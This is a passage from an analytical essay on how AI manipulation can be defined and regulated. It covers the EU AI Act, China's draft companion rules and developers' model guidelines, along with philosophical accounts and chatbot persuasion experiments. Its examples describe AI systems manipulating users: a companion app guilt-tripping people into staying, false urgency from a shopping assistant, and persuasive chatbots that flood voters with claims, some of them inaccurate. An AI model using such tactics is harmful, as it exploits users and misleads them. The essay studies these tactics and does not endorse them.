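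Nearly all of these standards are open to dispute. The word "relevant" raises the same problem here as it did for voters and food labels. An appeal for famine relief doesn't obviously benefit the donor, so it doesn't fit the remark about interests well, yet few people would call every such appeal manipulative. The guidelines also treat compliance with other laws on data protection and consumer rights as evidence that a practice is persuasion. This is convenient for companies, but it makes the line between persuasion and manipulation depend on what legislators already allow.

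Consent can make a large difference. According to the Commission's guidelines, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster isn't manipulative if it is transparent and users freely choose to use it on that basis. The same reasoning would seem to protect the exercise coach. But the Commission considers a well-being chatbot prohibited if it exploits people's vulnerabilities to get them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and someone could be expected to suffer a heart attack or similarly serious harm as a result. So even a coach whose user has asked for guilt trips would have to stop before pushing the user that far.

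In practice, the condition about significant harm settles many cases. Officials don't have to decide whether the message about the last two jackets is manipulative, because buying a jacket is very unlikely to harm anyone significantly. The EU can therefore manage with a loose definition of manipulation, as long as people can agree on which harms are significant.

### Rules for companions and for models

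In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft would bar providers from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. Providers would also have to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave a companion service easily, without trying to keep them talking.

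Some of these rules depend on values much more than others do. An official applying the rule about unreasonable decisions needs a view of what is reasonable. The rule about replacing social life is based on the view that time with people is better than time with a chatbot, which the woman who spends three hours a day on her companion app might deny. But anyone can check whether a reminder appeared after two hours or whether an app tried to stop someone leaving.

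Developers also have their own rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document about how they should think and behave. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The criteria are bypassing, exploitation and covertness. The main norm, that emotions should fit the facts, is close to Noggle's ideals, so people who apply it to a smoker will still have to decide how much fear is accurate.

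OpenAI's Model Spec, which serves a similar purpose for its models, starts from whose aims the assistant serves. In the 2025 versions, the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. It may write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate their political views. These rules rely on loyalty to the user and some idea of which facts and viewpoints are relevant. This leaves a difficulty when a company that uses the model has its own agenda, as a shop always does.

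Two other sets of rules cover what a model could do rather than any particular message. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, and lists persuasion as one of the means. Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company looks for models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm on a large scale.

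These rules fit their purpose well. A company deciding how closely to guard a model needs to know how much damage the model could do, and a model that can talk millions of people into something harmful is dangerous even if its arguments are excellent. But an engineer can't use DeepMind's threshold to decide whether a single guilt-tripping message is acceptable. The code's word "distortion" also implies a standard for what people would believe if their beliefs weren't distorted.

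### The five cases under four rules

The table applies the EU's ban, the Chinese draft and the two developers' documents to the five invented cases. No court, regulator or company has ruled on these cases, so the verdicts are an interpretation, and others may reasonably read the rules differently.

| Case | EU ban | Chinese draft (2025) | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
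| Stop-smoking chatbot | Allowed, since significant harm is unlikely | Probably not covered | Allowed if the fear is accurate and relevant | Probably allowed |
| Shopping assistant | Allowed, though consumer law also applies | Probably not covered | Probably allowed, since the urgency is real | Probably allowed, but the shop has an agenda |
| Companion app | Prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
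| Campaign chatbot | Probably allowed | Probably not covered | Unclear, and depends on how open it is about its side | Allowed for a general audience, but not if it exploits voters' characteristics |
| Exercise coach | Allowed unless it pushes users into danger | Unclear, and depends on how human-like it is | Probably allowed, because the user asked | Probably allowed, because the user asked |

The rules give the most similar results for the companion app, but they apply different tests. EU officials would have to show that the app was likely to do serious harm. The Commission's example is a companion that makes people emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. An app that only keeps people talking for an extra ten minutes might be legal in the EU and still break the other rules. The rules can differ without contradicting each other, because a developer can fairly hold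 its own model to a stricter standard than the one a government enforces on everyone with fines.

The EU ban is unlikely to cover the campaign chatbot, mainly because of the kind of harm involved rather than how the chatbot persuades people. The main harms that the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It also mentions broader harms to society, but mostly as effects that may accompany these four. A voter who gets a one-sided picture and votes accordingly has probably suffered none of the four. People who think that misleading voters is among the worst things a chatbot could do will conclude that the ban was designed for a different purpose.

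### Who chooses the purpose

The obvious objection is that this view lets whoever writes the rule decide what counts as manipulation. A company that earns money from long conversations could define manipulation as deception and then truthfully say that its app does not manipulate anyone. A government could define it to include its opponents' speeches. Because "manipulation" is a criticism, whoever defines it also decides what people will feel entitled to complain about. Barnhill's worry about excluded cases then applies to everything the definition leaves out.

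Defenders can reply that somebody makes this choice anyway. Philosophers who claim to have discovered what manipulation really is have also decided which cases matter most, perhaps without noticing. If a rule's drafters state its purpose, other people can argue that the purpose is bad or that the rule doesn't achieve it.

The history of the EU's ban partly supports this reply. The Commission proposed a narrow rule and the European Parliament had it widened. The Parliament's draft of June 2023 would also have protected people from systems that exploit their "known or predicted personality traits". The final text protects people whose vulnerability comes from their age, disability or social or economic situation, so anyone who thinks personality should count too can see that it is missing and campaign to add it. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the ban can complain to the national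 authorities, and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's interpretation.

The reply is weaker for rules that companies write for themselves. Anyone can read and criticise Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which is better than having to guess what the companies want. But a user who thinks a standard is wrong can't appeal to anyone outside the company. She can stop using the product, but that doesn't help much if her complaint is that the product makes it hard to stop.

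Letting people challenge a rule gives those who reject its standard a reason to put up with it, because they had a chance to argue against it and may get another. This doesn't make the rule neutral, but it is how democracies deal with most disagreements about values, and it may be the best a regulator can offer.

A rule's wording also affects how easily people can challenge it. If a law requires companion apps to let people leave when they ask, everyone can see what legislators decided, but if it forbids "appreciably impairing" someone's ability to decide, officials make much of the decision later, case by case, where fewer people will notice. This is a reason to prefer specific rules, but they are easier to get around. An app barred from making users feel guilty about leaving might learn to break off in the middle of an exciting story instead. To cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet,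 regulators will also need some general wording, and someone will have to use judgement to apply it.

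## Whether rational agency and bias can be identified without a standard of rationality

Much of the general wording in these rules concerns reasoning, such as references to bypassed rational agency or impaired decisions. Psychologists have spent half a century documenting the errors people make when they judge and decide. Engineers and officials could use the resulting list of biases and keep their own values out of it only if psychologists can recognise an error without first deciding how people ought to reason.

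### What counts as bypassing reason

The word "bypassed" was already a problem in Kenton and colleagues' definition, because a literal reading excludes most guilt trips and a looser one includes the stop-smoking chatbot's pictures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Cave has also discussed influence that works on motives people don't know they have. Extending the literal reading to cover such influence hardly helps with chatbots, because people read a chatbot's messages and think about them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The user has thought about the message whether he decides that the assistant is right or that his dinner is none of its business. A teenager whose friends press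 him to smoke has usually thought hard about what they will say if he refuses.

On the looser reading, manipulation includes any influence that works by something other than reasons the person has weighed, which covers much of moral education. A father who asks his daughter to imagine how her brother felt when she hit him is appealing to her feelings. According to the Stanford entry, it is hard to believe that every such appeal to the Golden Rule is manipulative.

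Testimony causes even more trouble. A patient who takes a pill because her doctor recommends it hasn't weighed the evidence for the drug, and probably couldn't. Most of us know our own date of birth only because someone told us. Doctors and parents still seem to engage our reason, because it is reasonable to trust them. But then we can't apply the criterion until we have decided whom it is reasonable to trust, and people will disagree about that when the speaker is a chatbot.

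We could similarly count fear and guilt as part of reasoning when they fit the situation, but we would then have to say when they fit, which is the question Noggle's ideals were meant to answer.

### Responding badly to reasons

Some philosophers have abandoned the bypassing account and say instead that manipulation interferes with how people respond to reasons. The Stanford entry quotes several versions. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Jason Hanna says manipulation must involve a non-rational influence that makes the person's deliberation worse. In 2018 Moti Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons perfectly well. Massimo Renzo wrote in 2025 that manipulators turn our ability to respond to reasons against us, so that we either fail to do what we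 have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

These accounts explain guilt trips better than the bypassing account does, because someone can think carefully and still respond to a reason that doesn't exist, such as a chatbot's loneliness.

Reasons can be objective, subjective, moral or prudential, among other kinds, and the Stanford entry notes that these accounts are hard to evaluate until someone specifies which kind they mean. The choice affects which influences count as manipulation. Suppose an accountant is about to report her employer for fraud, and a chatbot talks her out of it by dwelling on how hard it will be to find another job. The chatbot may have helped her respond to her reasons if only self-interest counts, but it may have manipulated her if moral reasons count too. Or suppose a driver has good evidence that a bridge is safe, although it is about to collapse, and a navigation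 app nags him into taking a longer road past its sponsor's restaurants. The app has moved him towards what he had most reason to do given the facts, but away from what he had most reason to do given what he knew.

Renzo's point about wrong reasons raises the same problem for the stop-smoking chatbot. A smoker who quits because he can't stand the pictures any longer has probably done what he had reason to do. Whether he did it for the wrong reason depends on whether disgust at a diseased lung is a way of appreciating the danger or a distraction from it.

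### The surgeon's two figures

Biases look more promising, because psychologists can produce them in a laboratory. For example, a surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. If a patient would agree to it after hearing the first figure but refuse after hearing the second, their reasoning has gone wrong. This judgement relies on the standard that the same facts should lead to the same choice. Hardly anyone disputes that standard, and we can apply it without judging whether the operation is a good idea.

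We can infer from the inconsistency that the patient has gone wrong somewhere, but not which of his two answers is the mistake. A surgeon who wants to avoid exploiting the bias needs to know what he would choose without it, and no wording is free of it. She could give both figures, but one has to come first, as the Stanford entry points out. She could toss a coin to decide which to quote, and then nobody would be steering him, but his decision might depend on the coin. Probably the best she can do is give both figures, let him take his time and ask him to explain his choice. This is good practice, but it rests on the view that slow, explained decisions are better than quick ones.

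The patient's response to the wording may not be an error. In 2003 the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued that a speaker's choice of words carries information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was. Similarly, a surgeon who talks about survival may be hinting that the odds are better than expected, and a patient who picks up the hint is interpreting her reasonably. On this view, the surgeon misleads him by talking about survival if the operation is unusually dangerous, but not if it is unusually safe.

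Other kinds of nudges raise the same question. A cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at eye level and may choose the fruit. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, perhaps partly because they disagree about which of these mechanisms are faults.

### Biases that may be good reasoning

The list of biases comes mostly from the heuristics-and-biases tradition that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started in the 1970s. They compared people's answers with the rules of logic and probability, and called systematic departures "biases". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks this is often the wrong comparison. He calls a mental shortcut ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, even if it ignores information or breaks a rule of logic.

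In Gerd Gigerenzer's best-known example, he and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly answered San Diego. All of the Germans did, although they knew less about American cities. Many of them had never heard of San Antonio, so they picked the city they recognised. This works because people are more likely to have heard of large cities.

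The two traditions can disagree about the shopping assistant. In one, a customer who hurries to buy one of the last two jackets may be showing a bias towards scarce things. In the other, she may be following a sensible rule for someone who doesn't know much about jackets, since things often sell out because other people have found them good. If the rule is sensible, the assistant has given her a useful cue rather than exploited a bias.

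Gigerenzer's approach also suggests an attractive account of exploitation, in which someone changes the environment so that a good rule gives bad results. Suppose the shop keeps 500 jackets in a warehouse but never puts more than two on sale at a time. The message is still true, but scarcity is no longer evidence of quality. Someone from the other tradition could accept this account, since Kahneman and Tversky also thought that shortcuts are usually useful.

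But to say that a rule works well, we have to decide what it should achieve. This is easy when the rule estimates the size of cities, because there is a right answer, but harder when it chooses lunch, because the tastiest food may not be the healthiest. We also have to choose the environment in which to judge the rule. Some researchers suggest that many biases made the best use of limited mental capacity in the environments where our ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reply that this approach is extremely difficult to apply in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A craving for sugar served people well when sugar was rare, but that doesn't settle whether an advertisement for cinnamon rolls exploits a weakness.

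### A shopper who takes whatever is at eye level

Armstrong and Mindermann showed why we can't learn from behaviour alone what each person wants. If we knew what each person wanted, we might be able to define a bias as whatever stops them from getting it, without a general theory of rationality.

Imagine a shop that sells muesli and crisps. On some days the muesli is at eye level and the crisps are on the bottom shelf, and on other days they are swapped. One shopper always takes whatever is at eye level. The table gives five explanations that all predict the same purchases.

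| What she wants | How she chooses | Does putting the crisps at eye level exploit a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Muesli | Grabs what is at eye level without thinking | Yes |
| Crisps | Grabs what is at eye level without thinking | No, it happens to help her |
| Whatever is easiest to reach | Gets what she wants | No |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit | No, she has nothing to lose |
| Whatever is hardest to reach | Always does the opposite of what she wants | Yes, but so does every other display |

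Watching her for another year won't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same purchases. But whether the shop is doing anything wrong depends on which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which states how much they want each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of their rationality and bias. If π stands for what the person does in every situation, then

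*p*(*R*) = π

An observer knows π and wants to find *R*, but for any *R* there is a planner that would produce π from it. A planner that produces π no matter what the person wants is enough to prove this, like a shopper who would grab the eye-level packet even if she hated it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of *p* and *R*. Three absurd pairs are always among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows π. In another, they want to do exactly what they do, and succeed. In the third, they want the opposite of everything they do, and always fail. Each takes barely more code than π itself. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects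 the person in each situation.

The paper gives reasons to think that realistic explanations are longer, but it doesn't prove this, and the shortest description of a human being may be as someone who wants certain things and pursues them imperfectly. Even then, another problem would remain. If we take any explanation that fits, reverse everything the person wants, and reverse the planner so that it aims for the worst result instead of the best, the new explanation fits just as well and is at most a few symbols longer. Someone who prefers simpler explanations would have to rely on those few symbols to distinguish a woman who loves her children from one who hates them and always fails to harm them.

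In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to manipulation. They suggest that an AI system overrides what someone wants when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, which is the gap between how well they could have done and how well they do. Suppose the shopper values muesli at 10 and crisps at 4. On days when the crisps are at eye level, she takes them and gets 4 instead of 10, so her regret is 6. If she wants whatever is easiest to reach, the same display causes her no regret. The definition is precise, but it can't be applied until someone has chosen between these explanations. They admit that it also has no natural zero, so a system that merely fails to help someone become perfectly rational counts as overriding them too.

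### Adding assumptions

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Most would say, for example, that a man who drives past his exit while daydreaming didn't want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone, so the practical question is how few of them a machine would need to make similar judgments.

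In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system can infer people's biases from their behaviour. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes people mostly get what they want might conclude that he enjoys losing sleep. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational, or that we already know what the person wants in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how they err. They tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid with built-in biases such as impatience and overconfidence. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that did the learning planned imprecisely,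 which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

A known bias can even help us infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they want more. This inference depends on our already knowing that the person is an optimist.

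More recent work has made the necessary assumptions clearer without removing them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats that behaviour alone does not determine what people want, and learns from tasks where their wants are known. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They prove that some methods can infer what such people want, but only by assuming that the people eventually learn to act well, and show that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences, beliefs and patience from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that experiments could help, because researchers can change a person's circumstances and see how their behaviour changes.

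Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give the clearest result on this. They model someone who repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how often each one succeeds. Suppose a user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An option that really succeeds 60% of the time will seem to succeed 80% of the time, because

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

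The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 80% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart.

Biechy and colleagues prove, however, that an observer can detect a bias that grows with confidence, as confirmation bias does, by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This is progress, though the test wouldn't always detect the simpler bias in which the user misreads a fixed share of failures. It would also be an odd test to run on customers, since a companion app would have to let people down on purpose to find out whether they reason well. The unbiased person in the model learns by the rules of probability theory, which is the standard Gigerenzer questions. The experiment therefore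 shows how far someone departs from that standard, but not that they ought to follow it.

Some assumptions are so modest that people with very different values would accept them. If the shop put both packets at eye level and the shopper took the muesli every time, most of us would conclude that she prefers it. That conclusion assumes that her taste doesn't depend on the shelf, but people are unlikely to object to that, whatever their politics. More people would dispute the assumption that no smoker really prefers the pleasure of smoking to a longer life.

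### Chatbots that persuade with facts

Telling people facts might seem an acceptable kind of influence on any theory of rationality. In large experiments since 2025 on how chatbots change political opinions, facts accounted for much of the persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models prompted to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving facts and evidence. The factual strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control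 group, while a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Most claims (81%) were accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot built to be as persuasive as possible would move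 opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues published a similar study in *Nature* the same week, with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that short conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points in an experiment on a ballot measure. Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts about policy persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' characters, and that models supporting right-wing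 candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, therefore worry that gaps in the models' knowledge may cause AI persuasion to spread errors unevenly.

In these experiments, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. It mostly made factual claims, and most of them were accurate. If this isn't rational persuasion, it is hard to see how a campaign could ever persuade people rationally.

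But rational persuasion requires reasons that people can assess, and it isn't clear that people assessed these. With the factual strategy, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and few people could check that many in a few minutes. They may have weighed each claim and found the case stronger as it grew, or they may have taken the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong. Both explanations predict that more claims persuade more people. Even relying on the number might be ecologically rational, because a person who can produce 25 relevant facts usually knows the subject, although a chatbot can produce them about anything.

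If people were weighing the claims, false ones should persuade them less, at least when they can spot them. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it was about as persuasive as before. This supports what David Rand, who worked on both studies, said about lies not being "more compelling than truth", but it also suggests that they were not much less compelling. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. People who can't check a claim may also be reasonable to accept it from a source that is usually right, as they are with a doctor.

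Other experiments have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages designed to make people think an issue through were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive about economics when people had been warned that it was politically biased. So people take some account of the source, but whether they are right to do so depends on whether the warning is true.

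*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that volume matters. The study set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. It kept an advantage even after the debaters received eight hours of coaching. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

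One might find this reassuring, since the AI has no hidden means of influence and only says more of what a well-informed person would say. One might also say that it persuades people by giving them more than they can assess. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how much a person ought to check before changing their mind. Hardly anyone checks much in practice, so a standard that required a lot of checking would be useless, because it would count every conversation with a well-informed friend as manipulative.

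Persuasion by facts wouldn't be neutral even if it were perfectly accurate. Argyle's commentary on both 2025 studies, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the democratic ideal of following the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The campaign chatbot gives its users reliable information about only one of them. Economists' models of "Bayesian persuasion" show that someone who controls what evidence people see can influence even perfectly rational listeners, so a one-sided chatbot could steer people who make no errors.

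### What would settle the dispute

Better experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could keep the number of claims fixed and vary how true and how relevant they are. If irrelevant claims changed people's opinions as much as relevant ones, it would be hard to argue that people were weighing the claims. Researchers could also give half of the participants an hour and a search engine, or show participants a week later which claims were false, along with the other side's best arguments, and see who changes their mind again. An opinion that someone keeps after all this is more plausibly their own than one they give up.

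Suppose an experiment finds that weak arguments persuade people half as well as strong ones. One reader will be impressed that people noticed the difference, and another will be alarmed that the weak arguments worked as well as they did. The experiment can't establish how much people ought to discount weak arguments.

For biases, it would be most useful for developers to state their assumptions. A shopping company could say it assumes that customers want what they choose when they have time and can see every option equally well. It could then compare those choices with the ones customers make when its assistant hurries them. Critics would know what the assumption was and might reject it, but I doubt many would for products like jackets and cereal.

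This will work much less well for the stop-smoking chatbot. A man might know the odds, give the same answer whether they are presented as deaths or as survivals, think about it for a month and still go on smoking. A psychologist could describe him as biased towards the present or as someone who likes cigarettes a great deal, and the number of packets he buys would fit either description.

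## Whether hidden intent can be established in an AI system

If we can't tell whether the smoker is making a mistake, it may be easier to look at whoever is influencing him. We could ask whether the company hid what its chatbot was doing, and whether anyone meant to frighten him. Many definitions of manipulation rely on questions like these. Answering them for an AI system requires deciding what counts as hiding something and what counts as intending an effect, even though they look like questions of fact.

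### Influence that goes unnoticed

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. This covertness explains why people feel played when they discover they were manipulated.

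Unnoticed influence isn't always manipulation. A patient may be unaware of the nurse who assists at their operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating them (Klenk 2022, *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*). Susser and colleagues can accept this, because they count hidden influence as manipulation only if the influencer also exploits a weakness.

Open manipulation is a bigger problem for them. Nagging is one example, and Klenk takes another from Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and tells her how pleasant it is to be drunk, without hiding the reason. She relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk adds a digital case of his own. Zaire, a marketing expert with no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She begins to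 have doubts, even though she knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it.

Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. Once we know about an influence, we can take it into account like any other fact, so strictly speaking nobody has manipulated us. This is plausible for a clumsy manipulator but less plausible for Zaire, because knowing about an influence doesn't always enable us to resist it. Wood found it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisements can manipulate us without deceiving us.

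Klenk also objects that this view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who tells a buyer to imagine her colleagues' faces would manipulate her only if she failed to see through him, even though he does the same thing either way. The companion app would likewise stop manipulating any user who read an article about its sulky goodbyes. Regulators might conclude that they should educate users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues could avoid this objection by counting attempts to hide an influence, whether or not they succeed, but someone would then have to show that the app made such an attempt.

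### What has to be hidden

A user may read the companion app's messages without realising that they are meant to keep her talking, or that they work by making her feel guilty. She may also not know that the company benefits from long conversations, or that training favoured these messages because they got people like her to stay longer.

Franklin and colleagues recommend other researchers' broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where people are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. They sensibly suggest checking for each kind of unawareness separately, but the checks can give different results. For example, a user may know that an app is designed to keep her using it but not know how much longer she stays because of it.

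A useful definition of covertness has to fall between two extremes, and to place it we need to know what users should have been told. If any ignorance of how a system works makes it covert, almost every AI system is covert. Carroll and colleagues think many may already qualify, since even their designers don't fully understand them. At the other extreme, if only messages that people can't see are covert, a chatbot can't influence anyone covertly by sending text.

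People don't always object when someone keeps quiet about something that affects them. Readers don't mind that a novelist never explains how she makes them cry, but patients do mind when a doctor doesn't mention that a drug company pays him, because they think they are entitled to know. Susser and colleagues recount that in 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenage users felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If it had, teenagers would have recognised the advertisements as advertisements, but they wouldn't have known why they were seeing them on a bad day. Most people would think the company should have disclosed the reason.

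People agree less about the shopping assistant. It tells the customer that two jackets are left, but not that the shop shows this message to hurry people. One could call this concealment, or one could say that a shop doesn't owe its customers an explanation of how it presents its goods.

The legal scholar Alan Strudler's account of manipulation might avoid the question of duty. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that manipulation changes behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware" of it. A developer could test this by telling half of the companion app's users how the goodbye messages came about. If those users then left sooner than the others, the messages' effect had depended on users not knowing. This would be better than asking users whether the app had influenced them, since Carroll and colleagues warn that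 such questions tend to prompt people to say yes. But the test would miss the Zaire case, and it would also flag some harmless silences. Few people would call a chef manipulative for not mentioning how much butter is in the sauce, even though diners might order less if they knew.

### How much intent a manipulator needs

Susser and colleagues also require intent, as most people do when they accuse a person of manipulation. Some philosophers require little of it. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it, even if you aren't aware that you are doing this.

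Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that young children can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans.

Baron's and Manne's accounts don't require a manipulator to be aware of manipulating, but they still require a mind. Joan has a grievance, whether or not she admits it to herself, and a reckless person ignores a risk. It is unclear whether the companion app has anything like a grievance or can ignore a risk, but its builders can be reckless. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes how this can happen through A/B testing, in which software tries different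 versions of a page on users and automatically installs the winner. A designer who only wanted a good website may therefore end up with one that exploits its visitors. Whether he was reckless depends on how closely he should have looked at the winning version.

Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than intent to mislead. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. A father who gets his son into a coat by calling it a superhero's cape knows that it is cold outside and wants the boy to be warm. He still acts manipulatively by this definition, because he isn't trying to show his son that it is cold. Klenk accepts such results and doesn't think this kind of manipulation is always wrong.

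His account works well for the companion app. The company would have kept any message that lengthened conversations, whether or not it showed users a reason to stay, so it acted manipulatively even though it never planned the guilt trips. The shopping assistant may also be manipulative. The news that two jackets are left does give customers a reason to decide quickly, but if the shop would have shown any message that raised sales, it didn't choose this one to give them a reason. Whether the stop-smoking chatbot is manipulative depends on why the company chose the pictures. It might have chosen them because they help smokers grasp the danger, or only because they make more people quit.

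Klenk says that his account, unlike Sunstein's, identifies manipulation without a theory of appropriate influence. This is partly right, because whether designers would have sent a notification anyway is a question about their decisions, which investigators could try to answer from emails and test results. But investigators would also have to decide whether a picture of a diseased lung reveals a reason to quit smoking or merely disgusts people. And they would need some idea of how much attention to users' reasons is enough, since a team that discussed those reasons for ten minutes hasn't entirely disregarded them.

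As Klenk admits, the account is also very broad, because sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He suspects that machines may be unable to aim at this, because most can't understand what a reason is. If so, the maths tutor manipulates its students whenever it influences them. His argument is weaker for current chatbots, which can set out reasons for and against almost anything. But that doesn't show that they choose their words to reveal reasons.

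### The streak of mud

Another view is that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to a 2022 work by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues. Even a looser sense has to exclude some things. Suppose a pedestrian mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and steps around it. The mud has changed what she does by giving her a false belief, and she hasn't noticed, but it would be absurd to say that the mud manipulated her. One could exclude the mud by requiring that whatever influences her is there partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud isn't there because it diverts pedestrians, but a streak that a shopkeeper painted to steer people past his window would be.

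The companion app meets this condition because training made its messages more common for the reason that they keep users talking. Nobody has to settle whether the app wants anything. The condition also excludes accidents. If a chatbot produced a hurtful sentence at random and the user happened to stay, the tendency of such sentences to keep people talking wouldn't explain why the chatbot produced it.

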